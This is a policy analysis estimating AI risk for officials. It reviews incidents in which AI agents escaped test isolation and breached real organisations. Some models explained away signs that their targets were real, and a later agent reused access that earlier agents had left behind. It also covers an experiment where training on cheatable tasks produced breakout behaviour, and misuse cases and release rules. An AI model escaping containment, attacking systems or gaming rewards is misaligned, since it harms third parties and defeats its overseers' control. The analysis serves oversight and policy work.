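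After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

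The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. It reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
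- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic sees a hint here that newer models behave better, but warns against relying on three uncontrolled cases. AISI's results are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 behaved badly despite being the newer of the two named models. It did so because it mistook the real world for a test. Its reasoning points to a problem with behaviour tests beyond the usual worry that a model will behave well because it detects one.

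| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | July 2026, with early signs from May | 25–28 July 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | 6 of 141,006 runs |
| Product safeguards | Off | Hacking filters off | Off, though the models kept their safety training |
| Route to the internet | Agents broke through the isolation | AISI allowed access | A mistake left access open |
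| Known harm | Breach of parts of Hugging Face's production systems | No lasting harm found | Breaches of three organisations |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | AISI's security monitoring | Anthropic, in a later review |

Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500 and AISI's rate of one in twelve measure different things. AISI counted both attempts and successes on one hard challenge with open internet access. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a huge variety of runs in which most agents may never have come near a real target. Neither rate estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

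### Misaligned systems or careless companies

Many people blame the companies more than the models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses, as its title indicates, on the company's response. The newsletter writer Alberto mentions both "uncontrollable technology" and "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence" as possible explanations, and considers the choice between them irrelevant to his argument. The choice matters to an assessor because carelessness makes it more likely that a system will have the opportunity to escape control and that people will fail to stop it, while misalignment increases its tendency to try, and the remedies differ.

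The evidence of carelessness is strong. Besides OpenAI's missed warnings, AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its policy on internet access as models improved. Anthropic did not notice the earliest intrusion for about three months, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

But carelessness mostly explains how the agents got out, not why they then attacked someone. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but a month later its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational security failure together with two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, by which models explained away signs that their targets were real. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

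The same post describes an experiment that connects the two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success at tasks, but some tasks are faulty and let the model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks, all taken from its real training environments. In simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The targets were simulated, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause. Still, the experiment suggests that a careless company can produce a misaligned model, as well as fail to contain one.

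An official has to estimate the risk from companies as they are, with broken tasks and on-call staff who misjudge alerts. The negligence explanation is not reassuring, because companies cannot be expected to stop making mistakes.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. That timing is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, reported by Pinsent Masons, that the incident was a publicity stunt.

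### Developers' ratings of their own models

Anthropic rates its models for alignment risk. On 24 July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated its assessment that another model, Fable 5, posed "very low" risk, and found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Anthropic's staff identified the three breaches the same day. A few small break-ins are compatible with a very low risk of catastrophe, so they do not refute the rating, but the card is very unlikely to have taken them into account.

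Anthropic rates the risk from the later Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Taken at face value, this is evidence from people who can examine the model closely that current models are not on the verge of escaping control, though "low" is less reassuring than "very low". Even before these incidents, the blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment methods were improving more slowly than capabilities, so the risk was rising although no disaster had occurred.

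A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. After a year without one, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises only from 50 to about 52 per cent, because a year without a catastrophe was likely under either figure.

A risk rating of "low" is too vague to use in a calculation. It might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and an official comparing two rules needs to know how much each would change the probability of losing control. A rating would be more useful if it included a range of probabilities and separate judgments of the model's capability, tendency and opportunity to escape control, and of the chance of stopping it.

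### Amodei's botnet forecast

In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under hidden control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Events have neither confirmed nor refuted his concern.

Amodei's forecast is about capability. He imagines a swarm with greater abilities and "a similar level of *misalignment*", and asks what it could do. He does not estimate how likely such a swarm is to escape or how quickly people would respond. The forecast could therefore be correct about what systems will be able to do and still describe an unlikely event.

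The July swarm was far below that level. It got into parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research network, along with a few outside accounts, whereas taking over the internet would require breaking into a vast number of unrelated networks. The agents also did not last long against a response. METR's analysis supports Hugging Face's report that it shut them out on 13 July, and a large share of the agents had stopped a day earlier when their runs ended. They needed OpenAI's computers to run, so OpenAI could end the whole episode by stopping the test.

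There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these doubts. First, a botnet can consist of ordinary malicious software, which could keep running after the company switched off the model that spread it. Second, a group of agents can persist even if no individual agent does. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had set up. Cleaning up after such a group therefore requires finding what the agents left behind as well as stopping them.

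The forecast would be more credible if groups of agents in sealed tests could keep their access to many differently defended networks while defenders tried to remove them. If agents running on far better models still lost access within hours, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. July's events show only that agents could break into a well-run company and that people could get them out.

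### How recursive self-improvement would change the estimate

Recursive self-improvement could raise capability so fast that a rating made in spring would be out of date by autumn. The other steps could get worse too. By spring 2026, for example, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. Faster development would put more pressure on such checks, which could make models more likely to misbehave.

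Supervision may not keep up either. The AI classifiers that METR used to search for faked records missed some that its staff knew about. If people have to rely on AI to monitor AI, their chance of stopping a system in time depends partly on monitoring models that also have weaknesses. AI could also reduce the risk by speeding up work on alignment and monitoring. Whether it helps more than it harms depends on which kind of research a company uses it for.

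The size of all this depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement, which is a fraction *f* of the size of the first. That one produces another, and so on. If *f* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies out. If *f* is 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten. If *f* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress keeps accelerating on its own until something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds it back.

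Amodei cites accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI to support his claim that self-improvement is already speeding up progress. Both companies have their own measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but these can mislead if read as measures of speed. If AI did half the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish at most twice as fast. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to do at least 90 per cent of the work. The companies also choose what to count, and few outsiders can check the results.

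Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which means *f* is still below 1. A weaker version of Amodei's claim could still hold, because feedback well below 1 can speed up progress considerably. But the finding is evidence against a runaway already being under way.

This offers officials only limited comfort, because the same arithmetic makes the total gain very sensitive to *f* as *f* approaches 1. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the gain, so a small error in measuring the feedback could then cause a large error in predicting capability. For now, the evidence supports reassessing models more often than past progress would suggest, but not assuming that each new model will be far beyond the last.

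### What the incidents imply for the two sample rules

A six-month hold on releases would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they all occurred in testing. OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

The testing that a hold requires also carries risks. At the rate Anthropic found, about 43 of a million further runs would end in a break-in. The true number should be lower because Anthropic has tightened its test environments, but lawmakers who required six months of tests without specifying how to contain them would be trusting that it is.

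The hold would also delay use of the public version of a model, which may be better guarded. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI was measuring its own product on one kind of task, and far more people use a public model, in circumstances that testers never thought of. The case for a hold depends on its tests finding faults that the company would then repair before release.

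A development limit that caps computing power might not have singled out the model behind the July attack, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. A cap that allowed one would probably have allowed the other. The two models seem to have differed more in behaviour than in size, and behaviour depends heavily on aspects of training that a count of operations does not measure.

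The development limit can slow the growth of capability while companies work on the rest of the chain. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. But a company that instead used the time to run more agents in poorly sealed tests would gain little. The limit on automated research also weakens the feedback directly, and how much this helps depends on how close that feedback is to sustaining itself.

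A limit on internal use that also covered training and testing would have come closest to covering the conduct behind the July incidents. It could require a company to confirm that a test environment is sealed and to halt a run when agents leave their assigned task. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June, and such a rule would have required them to stop the run.

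## Estimating the risk of deliberate misuse

People can lose control of an AI system without anyone wishing harm. Misuse starts with someone who does, so an assessor has to split it into different steps:

1. Intent: a person or group decides to attempt an attack.
2. Access: they get hold of a model that can help, by subscribing to it, downloading it or stealing it.
3. Uplift: the model raises their chance of success, compared with the other tools they could have used.
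4. Execution: they do the practical work, such as growing cells in a laboratory or getting past a company's defences.
5. Harm: the attack injures people or causes damage.

Rules for AI companies mainly affect access and uplift. They do little about intent and don't change the practical obstacles. Uplift is measured against what someone could do without the AI, so a chatbot that recites instructions anyone could find with a search engine provides no uplift, however alarming the conversation looks.

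### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1.0 per cent

If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the yearly chance rises to about 1.4 per cent. If AI leaves the groups' skills unchanged but encourages ten more groups to try, the chance rises to about 2 per cent. More attempts can therefore add more risk than uplift does, and studies that measure only how much a model helps its users do not count the extra attempts.

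The number of attempts is also the hardest figure to find, since groups that fail or give up seldom tell anyone. An official comparing two rules often doesn't need it. A rule that cut uplift from 1.4 to 1.2 would lower the risk by about a seventh whether there were ten attempts a year or fifty, as long as the rule didn't change the number of attempts.

The formula is less useful for hacking, where there are so many attempts that some are bound to succeed. The assessor can instead multiply the number of attempts by the success rate and the average damage. If 1,000 attempts a year each had a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 million in damage, the expected loss would be $50 million a year. If a tool made attempts so easy to launch that their number doubled, the expected loss would also double, even if no attacker became more skilful.

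### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of biological uplift. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the methods, and the staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

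Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent). The one-person difference is no evidence that chatbots hindered anyone, and only weak evidence that they didn't help. The study was designed for completion rates of about 40 per cent with chatbots and 19 per cent without. At the observed rates, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

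A statistical model fitted after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the worked example, that interval would put the yearly chance of a successful attack between 0.7 and 2.6 per cent.

An attacker has to complete many tasks in a row, but the researchers' results don't support compounding the uplift across them. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give an uplift of nearly 2.9, whereas the researchers estimated only 1.32 for completing the three core tasks together.

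The chatbot users got further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the weeks, the chatbot users thought less and less of the help they were getting, and the people without chatbots became more convinced that they were missing out.

These results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. For most of the trial, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and they had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points above GPT-5 on it. People may also have become better at getting useful answers from chatbots.

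Better test scores don't show how much uplift has grown, though. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems that arise in the lab. But models were already beating experts on biology tests in mid-2025, when novices gained so little from them. An official would learn far more from a similar trial with 2026 models than from any adjustment to the old figure.

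The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants had an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker might have colleagues to ask and more than eight weeks to work. Trained biologists may gain more than novices, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

### Known and novel biological weapons

A novice trying to recreate a known weapon needs different help from a trained scientist developing a new one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic therefore designed their safeguards mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, and it has put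 stronger restrictions on recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.

This is an admission of uncertainty, not a finding that the models provide dangerous uplift. It should raise the upper end of the estimated range, but it doesn't justify replacing a low estimate with a high one.

Anthropic also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and several had links to state institutions. The cases are therefore poor evidence about terrorists, but they are useful evidence about access to AI for such research.

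In one case, a platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model, so one company's restriction moved some of the work to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Safeguards were more effective against a researcher working on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its better models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest, which Anthropic judges provided mostly clerical help. But two other researchers redesigned toxins largely unimpeded. The filter was built to keep known weapons away from novices, and it could not reliably detect whether an expert intended a new molecule as a medicine or a poison.

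Harmful intent is hardest to detect in the people most able to cause harm. Anthropic observes that attackers who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated. Some participants in a weapons programme may not know its purpose. Many scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, for example, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

### Hacking in tests

AISI tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

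Some closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, have done better. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

The ranges are in some respects easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. The model starts with access, no one defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes a range can find its way through a poorly defended network after someone has let it in, but it might still fail against an alert security team.

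*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, and refused none, in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source software, however, Irregular found that code memorised from training had contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. Scores on familiar software may therefore overstate how well the model would perform on software that was not in its training data.

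Price matters as well as skill, because cheaper models allow more attempts. AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for 80 attempts with Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with V4-Pro. The comparison leaves out harder tasks, where a low price doesn't help if the model fails.

### Hacking and weapons work in practice

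In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) presents the operation as a fundamental shift, because AI ran much of it instead of only advising the hackers. By September 2026, Anthropic had found this way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals, so any advantage it gave states was not exclusive to them for long.

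Anthropic's later report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from thefts with real victims to software that may never have been deployed.

| Case | Who was behind it | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on Ukraine and other targets | An actor that Anthropic links to the Russian state hacking group Midnight Blizzard | Running fake login pages; rebuilding malicious software whenever security products detected it | Stole more than 300,000 identity records, email from at least eight organisations and drone software |
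| Theft and extortion | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Finding passwords, breaking in and copying data | Stole over a terabyte from one company and data on about 200 customers of another |
| Guided rocket | A group in northern Yemen | Writing guidance software | Fired a test rocket, which apparently failed |
| Drone swarm | Probably freelancers in Russia | Writing software to find and attack targets | Ran simulations and loaded code onto circuit boards |
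| Attacks on air defences | A researcher linked to Chinese military institutions | Writing software to choose and rank targets | Produced 12 versions of the software |

Only the first two rows describe known harm to victims. The table omits three other weapons-related cases: a proposal for an anti-torpedo system, purchases of goods with military uses, and intelligence on microwave weapons. These might help a military later, but an assessor shouldn't count a proposal or a computer simulation as an attack.

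Even for the thefts, it is hard to tell how much of the damage was due to AI. Anthropic believes that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. It has good evidence that the criminals worked quickly. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and there is no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. This evidence is therefore weaker than the laboratory trial as a measure of uplift, though it is much stronger evidence of harm because the victims were real.

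Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, which would make misuse look more advanced than it usually is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out a bias in the other direction, because Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and more capable attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. The Chinese researcher in the table was running a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and the group in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked offline.

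Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the reported misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Tighter safeguards and limited access may have worked, attackers may have had less opportunity to try, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. The other misuse involved models that Anthropic already sold more widely, which would have remained available even if it had delayed its next model.

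### How long an access rule keeps a capability out of reach

A capability lag is the time one group of developers needs to match what another has achieved. If American companies restrict a model, the lag of open-weight models roughly indicates how long it will be before a terrorist can download a similarly capable one.

| Measured by | Ability | Models or period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
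| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*. AISI's two figures suggest that the gap in hacking has narrowed, but Epoch's later estimate is near the top of AISI's latest range, and Epoch's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly. An official could reasonably plan for a lag of four to seven months without assuming that it is growing or shrinking.

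Epoch's four-month figure depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months. Epoch also suspects that its method understates the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

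AISI tested only two recent open-weight models, and only on hacking. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so its range can't be used for biology. It also doesn't claim that open-weight developers will match the unusually large advances it saw in GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic had GLM-5.3 attack known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. On this one test, open-weight developers needed about four months to come close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

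Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open-weight rivals as dangerous. British and American government institutes jointly tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found a wider gap. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models.

For some attackers, the delay is shorter than any of these figures. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen AI credentials for about three weeks, and scientists whom Anthropic had excluded bought covert access from resellers. Other attackers will need longer because they lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves. A small cult might need a hosting company to run the model, and that company might notice the cult's requests.

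### What the release hold would do

A terrorist who wants the abilities of a model under the six-month hold can wait for its release or look for an open-weight equivalent. If open-weight developers advance at their usual pace without help from the American model, the hold delays the terrorist by six months or by the open-weight models' lag behind the American model, whichever is shorter. A four-month lag would mean a four-month delay, while a seven-month lag would mean the full six.

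If those developers need to study or copy the American model before they can match it, the hold delays them too. The terrorist then waits the full six months for the American model, and an open-weight version without effective safeguards also arrives about six months later than it otherwise would have.

Because the hold applies to every new frontier model, American models on public sale would always be about six months behind the best finished ones. If independent open-weight developers were only four months behind, their models would become the most capable ones available to the public. A one-month hold would not have this effect at any of the lags in the table.

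As with a limit on access, the terrorist would have no better tool than before, but more attackers might switch to models that nobody monitors. AISI also found that safeguards were barely an obstacle when it tested open-weight models.

Whether switching raises the risk depends on how often the American company would have stopped the attacker. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a commercial model gives an uplift of 1.4 and an open-weight model gives 1.3. If every attacker switches, the overall risk rises if the company would have stopped more than about 7 per cent of them:

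1.3 > 1.4 × (1 − *d*), so *d* > 0.07

Here *d* is the chance that the company stops an attacker who would otherwise have succeeded. If only half of the attackers switch and the rest go back to search engines, the attackers' average uplift falls to 1.15, and the company would need to have stopped more than about 18 per cent of those who would otherwise have succeeded.

Nobody has measured *d*, and the cases give mixed evidence. Anthropic shut down the Russian and ShinyHunters operations only after they had stolen a great deal. It did better in biology, where its filters confined the bird-flu researcher to weak models. The argument that a hold drives attackers towards something worse is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking. But it applies only to attackers who would otherwise have stayed with a commercial model. A group that cares about secrecy and can run its own model already has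 reason to do so.

On balance, the release hold probably lowers the risk from non-state actors a little, mostly by denying novices a large new capability for a few months. It would not affect the older models that thieves already use. The benefit could disappear if the hold lasted longer than the lag and many poorly informed attackers moved to where they could not be monitored.

The hold would also hamper state hackers, since the Russian and Chinese groups in Anthropic's cases evidently found American models useful. But it would hamper them less than it would hamper a cult, because they have the staff and money to run other models.

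### What the development limit would do

The development limit would have a larger effect at first. If it stopped American models from improving on 1 January, attackers could still subscribe to the existing ones, but American companies would release nothing better. Open-weight developers who kept up their pace would reach the American level between May and August. After that, the tools available to terrorists would improve as fast as the open-weight models did, and the American limit would have little direct effect on those tools.

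The limit would work for longer if open-weight developers depended on American progress, agreed to similar limits or stopped publishing their weights. Otherwise, it would delay the misuse of AI for hacking by four to seven months, based on AISI's figures, and for biological weapons by an unknown period.

Terrorists could still gain if their tools kept improving while their targets' tools did not. For example, a hospital that bought its security software from American companies might have to defend itself with models no better than January's against attackers using a foreign model from the following autumn.

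Defenders could also switch to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But a company full of AI engineers can do this more easily than a hospital. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

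Defenders may already have little time to respond. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. If models like this kept improving under an American development limit, defenders would need to find flaws and deliver fixes faster, but the limit would slow progress on the American models that could help them.

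Strict rules are therefore most likely to help terrorists if they limit development for a long time, make no exception for defensive work, and are ignored by foreign open-weight developers. A short delay on releases is least likely to help them, because it ends before an open-weight equivalent is likely to appear.

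## Estimating what a rival state gains when one country slows down

A terrorist depends on AI that other people build, but a rival state can keep building its own while its competitor waits. David Sacks drew the usual conclusion when he said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. His figure for the lead is close to the best measurements, but to conclude that every month counts, we would also need to estimate how much a particular rule would shorten that lead and what China could do with a narrower gap.

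### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch measures the gap with its index of general ability. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 that April, so the best American model had passed DeepSeek's level about seven and a half months earlier. This estimate of the lag is rough because it comes from one pair of models, and the uncertainty ranges around their scores overlap.

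Release dates probably understate the American lead. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The writer adds two months for this, which would make the lead about nine months, but calls that a personal estimate.

Other recent figures are similar. An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations put the lag at six to eight months, while Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range of three to six months. The gap may now be widening and could reach nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips and to the reasoning of American models.

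These are all what the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. Judging a slowdown requires the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower keeps up the leader's past pace, and an American slowdown might change the follower's pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make the same objection in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. Only the homegrown part would be sure to keep growing if American companies slowed down.

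### How Chinese developers keep up

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to measure how much Chinese AI companies gain from American models. As ChinaTalk reports, IFP starts from computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese competitors, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

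Distillation lets a follower skip an expensive process of trial and error. To train a model to solve harder problems, an American company has it attempt them repeatedly and rewards success. Such methods now take up more than half of American companies' computing power, according to the Hindustan Times. A follower can instead send problems to the American model, record its answers and train its own model to imitate them. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. The examples came from DeepSeek's own best model, so the experiment shows how well distillation works but not how much DeepSeek has gained from American models.

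In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges that Chinese developers had used to copy its models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which mainly targeted software engineering and long tasks. Coding ability matters because a model that can program well can also help with hacking and with building its successor.

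Such figures measure how much the companies collected rather than how much their models improved. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything, and War on the Rocks warns that separating its effect from other causes would be complex. IFP had little direct evidence beyond DeepSeek's experiments. Saif Khan, a Washington researcher, similarly estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation, but this agreement is weak support if both estimates draw on the same scarce evidence.

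Anthropic's new defences may soon provide better evidence. The company says they have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow from about seven months towards 13. If it stays near seven, either distillation mattered less than IFP thinks or Chinese companies have got round the defences. A wider gap would still be hard to interpret, because the United States tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time.

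Distillation is only one form of fast-following, the progress a trailing developer makes more easily because someone else went first. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. A follower can wait a few months and buy the leader's training data for much less. Ideas also spread through publications, job changes and gossip. In an example from Epoch AI, a small academic team used limited public information to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total.

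Nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet, which limits how much a country can gain by copying. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance get ahead. Another report says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. If he is right about copying, it can help China catch up with the United States but not overtake it.

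### What a cut in computing power would cost

IFP's figures make it possible to estimate the cost of the development limit. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25:

lead from computing power = 3.25 months × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

If the limit halves the computing power that American companies can put into new models, their advantage falls from 16-fold to eightfold, or from four doublings to three. The lead from computing power then shrinks by only a quarter, from 13 months to 9.75.

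If American computing power is halved, the actual lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.25 if China still gains 6.5 months by copying, or to about 4.9 if copying closes half the lead that would otherwise exist. Either figure is possible for a single halving, but the first assumption cannot hold for very deep cuts. With American computing power at an eighth of its present level, it would put China 3.25 months ahead as a result of copying models weaker than its own.

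On these numbers, ChinaTalk's conclusion seems reasonable: such a limit would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. But this depends on how many months a doubling is worth. Astral Codex Ten puts the American advantage at tenfold and equates it with one to two years, which makes each doubling worth between 3.6 and 7.2 months. If the advantage is worth two years, copying must already be recovering about 17 of those 24 months to leave the seven-month gap that Epoch observes. Halving the tenfold advantage would then eliminate the lead if copying still recovered 17 months.

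How a legislator writes the limit matters at least as much as the size of the first cut. A rule that halves American computing power once, then lets it grow as fast as China's, shortens the American lead from computing power by 3.25 months in total, but a rule that freezes it at today's level shortens that lead by another 3.25 months each time Chinese computing power doubles. If Chinese computing power doubled every year, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would match American computing power after four years.

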